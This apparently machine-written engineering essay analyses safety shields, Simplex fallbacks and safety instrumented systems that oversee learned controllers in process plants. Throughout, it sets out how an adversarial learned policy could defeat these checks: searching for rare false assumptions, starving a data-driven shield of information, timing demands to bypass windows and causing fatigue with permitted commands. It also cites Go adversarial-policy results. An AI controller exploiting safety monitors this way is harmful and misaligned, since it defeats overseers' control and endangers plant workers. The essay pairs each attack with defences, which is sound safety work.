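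The evidence on neural networks seems to conflict. Gottschalk and colleagues found that changing the architecture made almost no difference to the correlation. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, found that it mattered a lot for models that detect objects in driving-simulator images. One model alone was wrong on 19% of detections. When they added a second model, both were wrong on 16% if the second was a close relative from the same family, and on 8% if it had a different design.

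The size of the change probably explains the difference. Gottschalk and colleagues only added one layer to a small network, while Nagao and Machida compared designs from different research groups. But even five different models shared errors on 4% of detections, and no voting rule can correct an error that every model makes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) similarly concludes from older work on conventional software that diversity can bring significant gains, but usually much smaller ones than independence would give.

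A fixed threshold is less prone to shared failures than any of these networks. The SIS on the tank does not classify anything, so it cannot share a learned controller's perception errors, but it can still rely on the same wrong limit.

### Computers, updates and valves

Engineers can remove most of the remaining dependencies with ordinary equipment and procedures.

| Shared part | How one cause reaches both layers | What removes it |
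|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash or an intruder affects every program on the computer | Separate computers for the learned controller, the shield and the SIS (S3A's separate chip did this for the shield) |
| Network | A failed switch or a flood of traffic holds up readings and commands | Direct wiring, and valves that close on loss of signal |
| Engineering workstation | Anyone who can change one program from it can change the others (the Triton intruders used one to reach an SIS) | A separate workstation for each layer, disconnected when idle |
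| Update channel | One bad release or one stolen signing key replaces the policy and the shield together | Separate keys and approvers, and updates on different dates |
| Bypass switch | One switch in the wrong position disables several layers | A switch and an alarm for each layer |

The update channel is a particular concern because one vendor may well supply both the policy and the shield. Signing the updates does not help if the same key signs both. Updating the two on different dates also protects against honest mistakes, because operators can see how the plant runs with the new policy while the old shield is still in place.

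The tank's shield and the learned controller share the final valve, which is the most expensive dependency to remove. A separate valve of the same type in the same pipe would face the same debris, so a different type is better. The valves may also share a supply of compressed air. If springs close them when the pressure drops, losing the air stops production but does not endanger the tank. Water in the air line is more dangerous because it can freeze or corrode both mechanisms so that neither valve moves.

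### The beta factor

Engineers quantify shared causes of failure with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a device's failures whose causes also disable the device paired with it.

Take a shield with a PFD of 0.1 and a SIF with a PFD of 0.02. If they were independent, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of demands. This is exactly what the tank needs for a risk reduction factor of 500. Now suppose that a tenth of the SIF's failures also disable the shield:

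shared failures = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

both fail = 0.002 + (0.1 − 0.002) × (0.02 − 0.002) ≈ 0.0038

The shared failures alone use up the whole allowance for overflows. With 0.1 control failures a year, the tank overflows about once in 2,700 years, but the owner's target was once in 5,000 years.

Lowering the shield's PFD tenfold, to 0.01, would hardly help, because both layers would still fail on about 0.0021 of demands. The owner has to remove the shared cause or improve the SIF. If β stayed at 0.1, the SIF would need a PFD of about 0.0105, roughly half its present value.

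β is hard to determine because there seems to be no published figure for a shield and a SIF, and measuring one is infeasible at the rates that matter. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the two systems together. For a joint PFD of 0.002, their formula gives about 1,350 demands, which would take 13,500 years to collect at the tank's rate of 0.1 demands a year. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence between separately written programs when the required reliability is extremely high. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in drawings, code and procedures, then choose a cautious β to allow for any they may have missed.

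### When the safety layer uses learned outputs

Independence can reduce performance, and some researchers deliberately give up some independence to avoid this. Synergistic Simplex, the self-driving design by Bansal and colleagues, lets the safety layer use the learned layer's lane detection. In the older design, the safety layer used no learned outputs, so it could not tell whether an obstacle was in the car's own lane and often braked for obstacles in the next one. In ten simulated drives past an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car with the older design finished the route once, and the car with lane detection finished it seven times.

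Neither version hit anything, even when the researchers put an undetected obstacle directly ahead. The learned layer alone crashed in all ten runs of that test.

The safety proof for Synergistic Simplex covers a failure of obstacle detection while lane detection works. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than the older design, though no riskier than having no safety layer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lane fault by itself causes an accident 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane fault stops Synergistic Simplex from correcting a missed obstacle half the time. With both faults present, the chance of an accident is 20% with the older design, 40% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% with no safety layer.

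The experiments do not measure how often that happens, because the researchers made only obstacle detection fail. They also assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. In their test car, one trained model produced both the lane and the obstacle outputs, so a fault in both at once seems plausible.

Relying on learned lane information to brake less may still be a good trade if the policy is only prone to error. The trade is much worse if the policy is adversarial, because the proof relies on correct lane information and a hostile learned layer could falsify both outputs together. A safety layer can guard against this by using learned outputs only to become more cautious, but that would remove the benefit of braking less.

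The same choice arises for the reactor whose safe temperature depends on the mixture. If the shield relies on the learned controller to identify the mixture, one misidentification raises the limit from 90°C to 120°C. Position switches on the feed valves could identify the mixture for the shield independently of the controller.

### Shields that learn from the policy's data

Some shields build their whole model of risk from the policy's behavior. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) presents one for systems where engineers know which transitions between states are possible but not how likely each one is.

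Whenever the learned controller takes an action, the software records the state, the action and the next state. After every 1,000 training runs, it estimates the probabilities from these records and computes a new shield. In the standard setting, the shield allows an action if it estimates at least a 95% chance that the system can stay safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those that are almost as safe as the safest one. In most of the five simulated environments, training with this shield led to about as many safety violations as training with a shield that had the true probabilities.

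The weakness is that the policy determines which data the shield gets. Suppose two actions are equally safe, and the policy has tried one 1,000 times and the other 10 times, all without an accident. At 95% confidence, the chance of an accident is below 0.3% for the familiar action but could be as high as 26% for the rare one. A shield that blocks any action whose chance of an accident could exceed 5% would allow the familiar action and block the rare one.

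Something similar happened in a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance. The policy visited rewarding states more often, which made them look safer than states with less data. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the shield could then keep the policy on an imperfect early route even if a safer one existed. About 8% of the finished policy's runs were still unsafe.

That policy was only pursuing its reward. An adversarial policy could distort the counts on purpose by depriving the shield of data about safe alternatives, or by collecting data about a risky region only under favourable conditions. The method assumes that the environment does not change and that the recorded state includes everything that affects the risk. On a real plant, changes in weather, wear and feed quality could all break these assumptions, and a policy that could detect such changes would have some control over how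 safe an action appears.

Engineers can defend against this by choosing the experiments themselves and recording the results on equipment that the policy cannot alter. New data could tighten the shield's limits automatically, but loosening them would need a review. The algorithm also ignores the shield in 5% of its training steps, when it picks random actions to gather data, so this kind of training should be done on a simulator.

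Maderbacher and colleagues' growing safe set is less exposed to this problem. The policy influences which states the software examines, but each new state needs a proof before it is added to the set, and repeated visits without an accident do not count as proof.

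## Whether a proof for every policy survives one that seeks its weak assumptions

A shield's proof covers hostile policies only while the model, the measurements and the valves behave as the proof assumes. A hostile policy can therefore cause an accident only when one of these assumptions is false, which happens at times in every plant. How much this matters depends on whether the policy encounters those times by chance or searches for them.

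### Chance and search

Suppose one of the tank's assumptions is false for one hour in every 10,000, at random times. An erroneous policy that sends 20 dangerous commands a year, also at random, has a chance of about 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2% a year of sending one in a bad hour. An adversarial policy that can recognise a bad hour only has to wait for one. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that at least one of them is bad is

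1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8760 ≈ 0.58

The flaw is the same size in both cases, but the yearly risk is nearly 300 times higher. If the policy can also steer the plant into the flaw, it doesn't have to wait, so the flaw's rarity gives no protection.

Reinforcement learning can carry out this kind of search without an intruder, because it looks for commands that score well. If the training simulator includes the shield and the same flaw, and the reward is higher beyond the limit, training will tend to find the gap. Engineers can penalise the hazard in the reward and also check the highest-scoring training runs for time spent close to a limit.

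### What search finds and testing misses

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much the results of random testing can differ from those of a deliberate search for failures. They trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 trials from random starting positions. Someone who ran 10,000 such trials would have had a 91% chance of seeing no fall.

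The researchers then trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using falls by earlier versions of the agent that fell more often. With this network, they needed a median of 33 trials to find a fall. At one trial a day, 33 trials would take a month, while 110,000 would take 300 years. For a simulated car, the number of trials needed dropped from about 1,000 to 5.

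The method works only if earlier versions of the policy fail in similar ways to the final one, so it would probably miss a planted trigger. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. A low failure rate in random tests is even weaker evidence if the policy may be adversarial.

Go programs show the same thing at a much higher level of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which worked when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. They blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained again. The new adversary exploited the way KataGo misjudged large ring-shaped groups of stones, and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.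 Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained the adversary against the strengthened program and raised its win rate from 0 to 92%, using 8% of the compute that the defence had used. They then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The resulting program beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary won 81% of games against it after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. A third defence used a different type of neural network and lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary.

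The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the program examined eight times as many positions per move. Another adversary still won 42% of games against a program that searched much more deeply.

None of these Go programs had a proof, and a switch that only compares a level with 9.18 m makes no learned judgement that an attacker could exploit. The Go results are direct evidence against trusting a shield that contains a neural network and has only been tested. They are also evidence against trusting any proof assumption supported only by testing. The attackers could practise without limit against a copy of their opponent, which a policy in a plant normally cannot do. Owners can keep it that way by restricting access to the shield's code and to simulators that include it, although a security engineer would assume that a determined attacker gets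 both.

### Bounds on the model and on disturbances

The tank's proof relies on a maximum rise of 0.2 m per minute. If engineers took that figure from a year of records, it reflects only the situations that the old controller created. If that controller never opened the valve fully while the supply pressure was high, nobody knows how fast the level rises under those conditions, and a learned controller may well create them.

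Calculating the bound from the largest flow that the pipe and valve can pass at the highest supply pressure is safer. The shield can also check the bound during operation. If the level rises at 0.25 m per minute, it gains 5 cm more in a minute than the model allows, which a level transmitter should easily detect. The fallback can then take over until somebody has corrected the model. This check helps only if the fast rise starts low enough to leave a minute for detection, so the shield still needs its margin.

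Statistical bounds on disturbances can also fail when the disturbances are linked. Engineers might estimate from records that a surge from the upstream unit coincides with a loss of steam pressure once in 50 years, but that estimate assumes the two events are independent. Where several learned agents coordinate, as at Fadhili, a disturbance to one unit may be another agent's command. The proof must then cover the worst surge that the upstream valve can produce, however rare such surges have been.

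The choice of adversary matters just as much. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) models the defence of computer networks as a game with separate specifications for what the defender must prevent and what the adversary can do. It proves that restricting the adversary can only enlarge the set of winning states or leave it unchanged. An engineer who can't complete a proof can therefore get closer by assuming a weaker adversary. One safeguard is to have somebody outside the project set the adversary's limits before anyone computes the safe set.

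### Honest measurements

*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) shows that false sensor data can cause a filter to accept unsafe commands. The filter's calculation is still correct, but it applies to a state the plant is not in.

The usual defence is an anomaly detector, which compares each measurement with a model's prediction and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Arnström and Teixeira propose a second detector that checks the direction of the differences. A healthy sensor's errors should fall on both sides of the prediction. If the measurements keep placing the plant further inside the safe set than the model predicts, the detector raises an alarm even when each difference is small.

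On the tank, this means readings persistently lower than the inflow and outflow imply. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, twenty low readings in a row would happen by chance about once in a million sequences. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, so engineers would have to set the alarm threshold from the plant's own data. The detector would also catch a transmitter that is slowly drifting in the dangerous direction, even without manipulation. But it needs a good model for its predictions, so it cannot make up for a bad one.

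A learned controller normally cannot change a measurement. Owners can keep it that way by wiring the shield's transmitter directly to the shield, with no path through the computer that runs the policy.

### Damage from permitted commands

In 2007, the Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its circuit breakers. These operations are routine, but their timing put the machine under mechanical stress it was not built for. Stuxnet also did its damage through a routine operation, changing the speed of centrifuges, which made many of them wear out early.

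A safe set for levels, temperatures or voltages can miss this type of hazard completely, because the harm depends on the history of commands. Metal fatigue is a common example. Engineers often estimate it with Miner's rule, which adds up the share of a part's life that each kind of load has used:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles of one size so far, and N₁ is the number of cycles of that size that would break the part. The part is expected to fail when D reaches 1.

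A hypothetical vessel can survive 10,000 full swings between its lowest and highest permitted temperatures. At one swing a day, it lasts 27 years. A policy that makes a full swing every half hour wears it out in about seven months without exceeding a temperature limit. An erroneous policy could do this too, by oscillating around its target, for instance, but operators would probably notice the effect on the product. An adversarial policy might cause wear that doesn't affect the product noticeably.

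Adding D to the state that the shield monitors fixes this. If the shield limits D's growth to 0.05 a year, the policy can make up to 500 full swings a year, and the proof then covers fatigue as well as temperature. For generators, relays can block reconnection until the machine is synchronized with the grid.

To find such hazards, analysts doing a hazard study for a learned controller should consider what would happen if the controller sent each permitted command as often as it could. Inspections and vibration sensors can then catch hazards the study missed.

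A certificate can also leave out how well the system works. Hsain and Almuhammadi certified all five of their networks as defensible. Against a learning adversary, one network kept 80.7% of its computers clean on average, while another with a nearly identical formal structure kept only 22.7%, although both met the written requirement.

### Units that are safe only separately

Suppose two reactors share a cooling water supply. The proof for each shield assumes that its reactor can draw up to 60% of the supply in an emergency. Each proof is correct while the other reactor needs little water, but together the reactors may need 120%.

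If the two reactors each need their maximum 1% of the time, independently of each other, both need it at once for about 53 minutes a year. A hot day would make the overlap more likely. A policy that runs both reactors can cause the overlap at any time, with commands that each shield accepts.

Engineers can prevent this by reserving half of the water for each reactor. Each proof may then assume that only 50% of the water is available, and a fixed restriction in the pipe stops either reactor from taking more. Alternatively, one shield can supervise both reactors and treat their total demand for water as part of the state. The reservation is easier to verify, but each reactor has to run more gently than it could on its own. The shared shield lets the reactors run somewhat less gently, but its proof is harder.

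### A fallback that carries its own risk

A Simplex proof covers any number of switches to the fallback, but it assumes that the fallback works every time and does no harm. In a real plant, rapid cooling stresses a vessel, valves wear, and the restart afterwards is one of the more dangerous periods of operation.

Suppose one in 2,000 switches to the fallback leads to an accident. An erroneous policy that triggers the fallback four times a year adds 0.2% to the yearly accident risk. A policy that drives the plant to the switching boundary every day adds about 18%, even though the shield works as designed each time.

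A latched switch slows this down but does not stop it if control returns to the learned controller whenever the state has recovered. Engineers can also limit the number of switches. If the learned controller stays disconnected after its third switch in a month until somebody has found the cause, there can be at most 36 switches a year, and the added risk is at most 1.8%. Action filters make small corrections that may be harmless individually, so engineers should limit the valve movement or wear they cause instead of the number of corrections.

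### Risk that adds up

In some systems, safety is uncertain even when every assumption holds. If most commands carry a tiny chance of an accident, a shield that allows no risk blocks most commands. A probabilistic shield instead allows a command whose risk is below a threshold.

A small threshold for each step does not keep the total small. A policy that takes an allowed risk of 0.001 at every step has an accident within 1,000 steps with probability

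1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

With a decision every six seconds, 1,000 steps take 100 minutes. An erroneous policy that happened to take this risk once in that time, and was otherwise safe, would have a 0.1% chance of an accident.

Many probabilistic shields do not solve the problem of risk accumulating over many steps. Brorholt and colleagues gave their shield no memory to keep the computation manageable, so it does not account for the risk that the policy has already taken. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the total risk, but the bound grows in proportion to time. At 0.001 per step, such a bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and no longer guarantees anything. Pranger and Könighofer used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in an ordinary test environment, but set the permitted risk to zero when the environment contained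 an opponent. Zero is the right choice against an adversary wherever a plant can operate under that restriction.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested how much it matters that a standard probabilistic shield ignores past choices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with some probability.) In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent that ignored safety crashed 24% of the time. With the crash limit set at 20%, the standard shield allowed essentially every action, and the crash rate stayed at 24%. A shield that took account of past choices kept the crash rate at 20% and allowed 66% of the agent's actions. A classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk, allowed only 21% of them.

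They also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without restricting some policies that meet it. In their example, the system enters one of two branches with equal probability, and each branch offers an action that certainly ends in an accident. The limit is 0.5. A policy that would take the fatal action in only one branch meets the limit, while a policy that would take it in both always has an accident. Only one branch occurs, so the shield cannot distinguish these policies. It has to block some policies that meet the limit or allow one that exceeds it.

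Their practical solution starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. Software then adds choices from the agent's records one at a time, and keeps each one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The guarantee holds if the software updates the shield between episodes, but updating it at every step can let unsafe policies through, even though each version of the shield is safe. A plant that runs continuously has no natural episodes, so its owner would have to update the shield at shutdowns or other fixed points.

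*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a budget for the total probability of an accident. Before each step, the policy must specify how it would divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. In the example with two branches, it could assign 1 to one branch and 0 to the other, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, but it could not assign 1 to both. This allocation provides the information that the shield in Heck and colleagues' proof lacks, but an existing controller needs an added component to choose it.

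The shield is called robust because it uses a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in that range. Suppose the remaining risk budget is 0.01 and a command leads to a risky state with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The shield uses 0.2, so the risky state can receive a budget of at most 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05. A shield with a single estimate of 0.1 would allow a budget of 0.1. If the true probability were 0.2, the policy could then take a total risk of 0.02, twice the limit. In the experiments, shields with single estimates often exceeded the limit when data were scarce, while the robust ones met it. With few samples, the robust shields were cautious and earned less reward, and sometimes the researchers could not construct one.

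The robust shield still depends on assumptions that a search could exploit. The researchers had a simulator in which they could sample every action in every state, up to 20,000 times each, but samples can't show that a transition is impossible. If a transition never appears in 20,000 samples, its probability could still be as high as 0.00015 at 95% confidence. At that probability, a policy that repeated the action 5,000 times would have about an even chance of causing the transition. The method therefore needs a known list of possible transitions, or a known minimum probability for each. Its guarantee also holds with only 95% overall confidence, so there is up to a one in twenty chance that some true probability is outside its range.

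Other methods make different assumptions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on which the robust shield builds, needs exact probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model. It attaches a risk budget to each state, but its guarantee is approximate and concerns expected cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds a run's total cost if the per-step limits add up to no more than the budget and the fallback always meets the current limit.

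*RECREG* (2026) applies the same idea to probability. The risks allowed at successive steps must add up to no more than the total allowed risk, and the recovery policy must be safe enough from the start. One schedule that meets the first condition allows each step half the risk of the step before. With a total of 0.01, the first step gets 0.005 and the tenth only about 0.00001. A plant that makes 14,400 decisions a day would use up almost the whole allowance in its first minute and have to run on the safest commands from then on.

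An owner could renew the budget every year, which would make it a limit on yearly risk. The actual risk from an erroneous policy may stay far below that limit, but engineers should expect an adversarial policy to use the whole budget, perhaps on the first day.

### A list that engineers can check

Runtime-assurance researchers can accept all of this and still defend the shield. Without one, the owner has to trust a neural network whose behaviour nobody can check in every situation. With one, the owner has to trust a short list of statements about the plant. For the tank, the list might look like this:

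| Assumption | Check before start-up | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|
| The level rises by at most 0.2 m per minute | Calculate the largest flow the pipe can pass | Compare the measured rise with the bound |
| The valve closes within 1.5 minutes | Time it at full flow | Time it at every intervention |
| The transmitter reads correctly | Calibrate it against a manual measurement | Compare it with a second type of gauge |
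| The shield's command reaches the valve | Trace and test the wiring | Read a position switch on the valve |
| The limits cover every serious hazard | Hold a hazard study | Inspect the equipment for unexpected wear |

This is an advantage because retraining the policy leaves most of the list unchanged, while the Go defenders had to start another round for each new adversary. A skilled attacker gains nothing from a valve that closes in time. A technician can also check most items with a stopwatch or a drawing.

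Engineers can also search for weak assumptions by training a policy that is rewarded only for causing an overflow. They can run it on their most detailed simulator with the shield in place and correct any assumption it breaks. If the policy can't cause an overflow, that is evidence that the shield works in the simulator, but not necessarily in the plant.

The last item is the hardest to check because no test can show that a list of hazards is complete. Engineers had been connecting generators to power grids for about a century before the Aurora test, yet the protection on the test generator did not stop the commands that wrecked it.

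## Whether a probability of failure means anything under attack

A LOPA multiplies the frequency of demands by a PFD. The result is right only if demands arrive regardless of whether the protection layer is working. Demands caused by failing pumps and sticking valves meet that condition fairly well. Demands caused by a learned controller may not, because its commands affect how often the SIS has to act and, if the controller has the right information, when the SIS has to act.

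### From an average to an accident rate

The SIF that the tank needs if its shield earns a credit of 10 has a PFD of 0.02. It fails dangerously at a rate r of 0.04 a year, and technicians test it once a year. Schüller, Brinkman and colleagues (1997) explain in *Methods for determining and processing probabilities*, a Dutch government handbook, that the chance that such a device has failed is zero just after a test and grows until the next one. For this SIF, it reaches 0.039 on the last day before the next test. The average, 0.02, is the right figure for a demand equally likely to come at any point in the interval.

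Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also defines the PFD as the average fraction of time that a SIF is down. This definition does not include the demand rate, so a policy that causes more demands changes the number of accidents but not the PFD.

Suppose the SIF fails when a time s remains before the next test. Nobody notices until either the test or a demand. If demands arrive at random at a rate of D a year, the chance that at least one arrives first is 1 − e^(−Ds). When failures are rare, s is equally likely to be anything between 0 and the test interval T, so the average chance is

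(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−Ds)) ds = 1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ (DT)

The SIF fails r times a year, which gives

accident rate = r × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ (DT)]

This assumes that every test finds every fault and that the plant repairs the SIF after an accident. If demands are rare, the bracket is close to DT/2 and the accident rate is DrT/2, which is the demand rate times the PFD, as in a LOPA. If demands are frequent, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident rate approaches r, because a demand nearly always arrives before the next test. Schüller and colleagues derive the same limit differently. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) covers low, medium and high demand with one exact expression.

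| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | Accidents a year from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.039 |

The first row shows the tank as designed, which overflows once in 5,000 years. In the last row, it overflows about once in 25 years, nearly 200 times as often, with the same valve, transmitter and yearly test. The SIF would still be SIL 1 by either measure, since 0.04 failures a year is about 4.6 per million hours. To meet the target under constant demand, it could fail only 0.0002 times a year, which is in the SIL 3 band.

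The demand rate can be wrong even without an attacker. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* warns that plants cannot check their predicted demand rates before they start operating, and that accidents can occur at almost ten times the tolerable rate even when the SIF meets its design criteria. The second row of the table is an example. exida recommends that designers never assume a rate below some minimum, such as one demand in ten years. For the tank, this would remove all of the shield's credit, which comes from lowering the assumed rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per year.

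### Where low demand ends

IEC 61511 distinguishes between rare and frequent demands. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the standard's three modes. A SIF is in low-demand mode if it faces at most one demand a year, in high-demand mode if it faces more, and in continuous mode if it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for low-demand mode and the hourly rate of dangerous failures for continuous mode. For high-demand mode, the standard permits either measure but gives no guidance on choosing between them.

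Hokstad, in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary", and the formula supports this because its result depends on DT, the number of demands per test interval. With one demand a year and a yearly test, the ordinary LOPA multiplication overstates the accident rate by about a third. With a test only every five years, it overstates the rate threefold. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 also limited the number of demands per test interval, and *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, still applies that limit. The simple PFD equation is suitable only if there is at most one demand a year and no more than two per test interval.

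Kenexis reports that some companies test twice as often as they expect demands, which would mean two tests a week at one demand a week. Lundteigen and colleagues work through the example of a gas flare system whose SIF has a mechanical pressure device behind it. Technicians would have to test the SIF about four times a year at two demands a year, and about 36 times a year at twenty. The researchers consider testing on that scale unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment.

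Frequent demands can help, because each successful trip shows that the SIF was working at that moment. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) simulated a system with two redundant channels. With long test intervals, the accident rate first rose with the demand rate and then fell, because demands began to reveal one failed channel before the second failed. The plant gets this benefit only if staff record each demand and check both channels afterwards. With a single channel, like the one on the tank, the first demand after a failure leads to an accident.

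Engineers place a SIF above or below the boundary of one demand a year using a rate they predicted during design. A retrained or compromised policy can take the SIF across that boundary within a month, with no change to the SIF and nothing for a technician to find. The official guidance to IEC 61511 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition tells owners to review the demand rate periodically and, if it is higher than they assumed, possibly adjust the SIL. This is a sensible way to catch an erroneous policy, but if the review is annual, an adversarial policy could cause fifty demands before it takes place.

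### Limiting restarts after a trip

A firm rule about restarts would act sooner. After any SIS trip, the plant would restart on conventional control, and the learned controller would stay out of service until somebody had found the cause.

If the first demand comes at a random time, the probability that the SIF has already failed is 2%. If demands then follow every week, each one adds only about 0.08%, because the SIF was working a week earlier, but a year of them adds about 4%. The rule removes this later risk, which would otherwise keep growing, but not the 2% from the first demand. For a tank whose owner tolerates 0.0002 overflows a year, that 2% equals a century of tolerated risk.

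The rule also depends on investigators finding the true cause. If they wrongly blame a surge in the supply and put the same policy back, the next demand brings another risk of failure. It would be prudent to require a positive explanation before the policy returns, and to remove it permanently if a second trip is unexplained.

### Choosing the moment

Frequent trips would at least attract attention. A policy that could time a demand on the safety system might need only one to cause harm, and the danger of that demand depends on what information the policy has.

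| Information available to the policy | Chance that one demand meets a failed SIF |
|---|---|
| None about the SIF | 0.02 on average |
| The dates of the yearly tests | Up to 0.039, just before a test |
| Whether the SIF is working | 1, while it is not |

A bypass is the clearest case, because people know about it in advance. Suppose technicians bypass the tank's SIF for 20 hours a year for maintenance. A demand at a random time falls in those hours with probability 20 ÷ 8,760 = 0.0023. Lundteigen and Rausand allow engineers to include such known downtime in the PFD if the plant keeps running, so the tank's PFD would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.022. But if the controller is adversarial and has access to the bypass status, it can time a demand to fall in those hours, so 0.0023 is no longer a useful estimate of the risk.

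A faulty policy can break the same assumption by accident. Plants often bypass safety functions during start-up, when readings are outside their normal range, and a policy trained mostly on steady operation is likely to make more mistakes then. If a tenth of its dangerous commands fell within the 20 hours, the probability that the SIF was bypassed when one arrived would be 0.1, over forty times the probability for demands at random times.

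The best defence against both kinds of policy is to wire the bypass switch so that turning it also disconnects the learned controller's output and hands the valve to a PID loop or an operator. The policy might still detect the bypass, but it could not control the valve while the bypass lasted. On the tank, this means losing 20 hours of learned control a year, about 0.2% of the total. The connection should be physical, since staff can easily forget an instruction during a busy repair.

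Disconnection does not help with faults that nobody has found, so the owner still has to withhold SIS readings and records from the policy. Removing the obvious signals may not be enough, because others can carry the same information. For instance, operators may lower the target level whenever the SIS transmitter is malfunctioning. Engineers can check for this by training a separate model to predict the SIS's condition from the policy's inputs. If it does better than chance, some input reveals the condition and needs to be removed or made less precise.

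### Buncefield

In the accidental explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, a protection layer was inoperable when a demand on it arose. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the underlying causes, gives the sequence. Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 on a Saturday evening. At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck, so the control room's alarms could not sound, and the tank kept filling. The independent high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but a missing padlock had left it inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:00, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

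The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, a rate of about 50 a year, as in the last row of the table. Most of these faults placed no demand on the switch, because supervisors noticed them or the tank was not close to full. But because the backup switch was not working, the site depended on somebody noticing every time the gauge stuck.

The PFD formula also assumes that a device works just after a test. This assumption failed for the switch at Buncefield, and a better estimate of r would not have fixed that. Technicians left the switch's test lever unsecured after the periodic tests, either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it. Testing could therefore disable the switch, so testing it more often would not have made the tank safer.

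An earlier episode is closer to the bypass problem. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, yet the tank stayed in use until a new switch arrived on 1 July. A neighbouring petrol tank ran without a switch for at least nine months. The three months on Tank 912 alone meant that a demand at a random time in 2004 had almost a one in four chance of coming when the tank had no working switch. No adversary was waiting to exploit the fault, but if a learned controller had been running the tank and could read a log of the defect, the site would have been relying on the controller's good behaviour for all three months. Disconnecting the controller whenever a safety function is known to be out of order, even if nobody has formally bypassed it, would remove that reliance.

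### Putting attacks into a LOPA

Some analysts include attacks in the calculation. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) starts from the fact that many plants link the control system and the SIS to exchange data. An intruder in the control system may then reach the SIS, so a LOPA can no longer treat the two as independent. The paper's method adds attacks as a cause of accidents and accounts for SIS failures caused by either a physical fault or an attack.

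They applied it to a simulated chemical reactor with a real industrial control system, at Qatar University. The accident was an overflow that could kill two or more people, with a target of once in a million years. They assumed one successful attack on the control system in a hundred years. The SIF's required risk reduction factor then depended heavily on how secure the SIS was:

| Assumption | Required factor |
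|---|---|
| No attacks (ordinary LOPA) | 113 |
| Attacks on the control system, but an SIS that nobody can hack | 117 |
| A 0.3% chance that a direct attack on the SIS succeeds, and a 4.3% chance that an intruder reaches it through the control system | 500 |

The argument for doing this is that an ordinary LOPA already puts the figure for attacks at zero, which is certainly wrong. A number also lets an owner compare a second valve with a better firewall. In the reactor example, the formula implies that blocking the route from the control system to the SIS would lower the required factor from 500 to about 210. An engineer could use that reduction to justify the cost of removing a data link.

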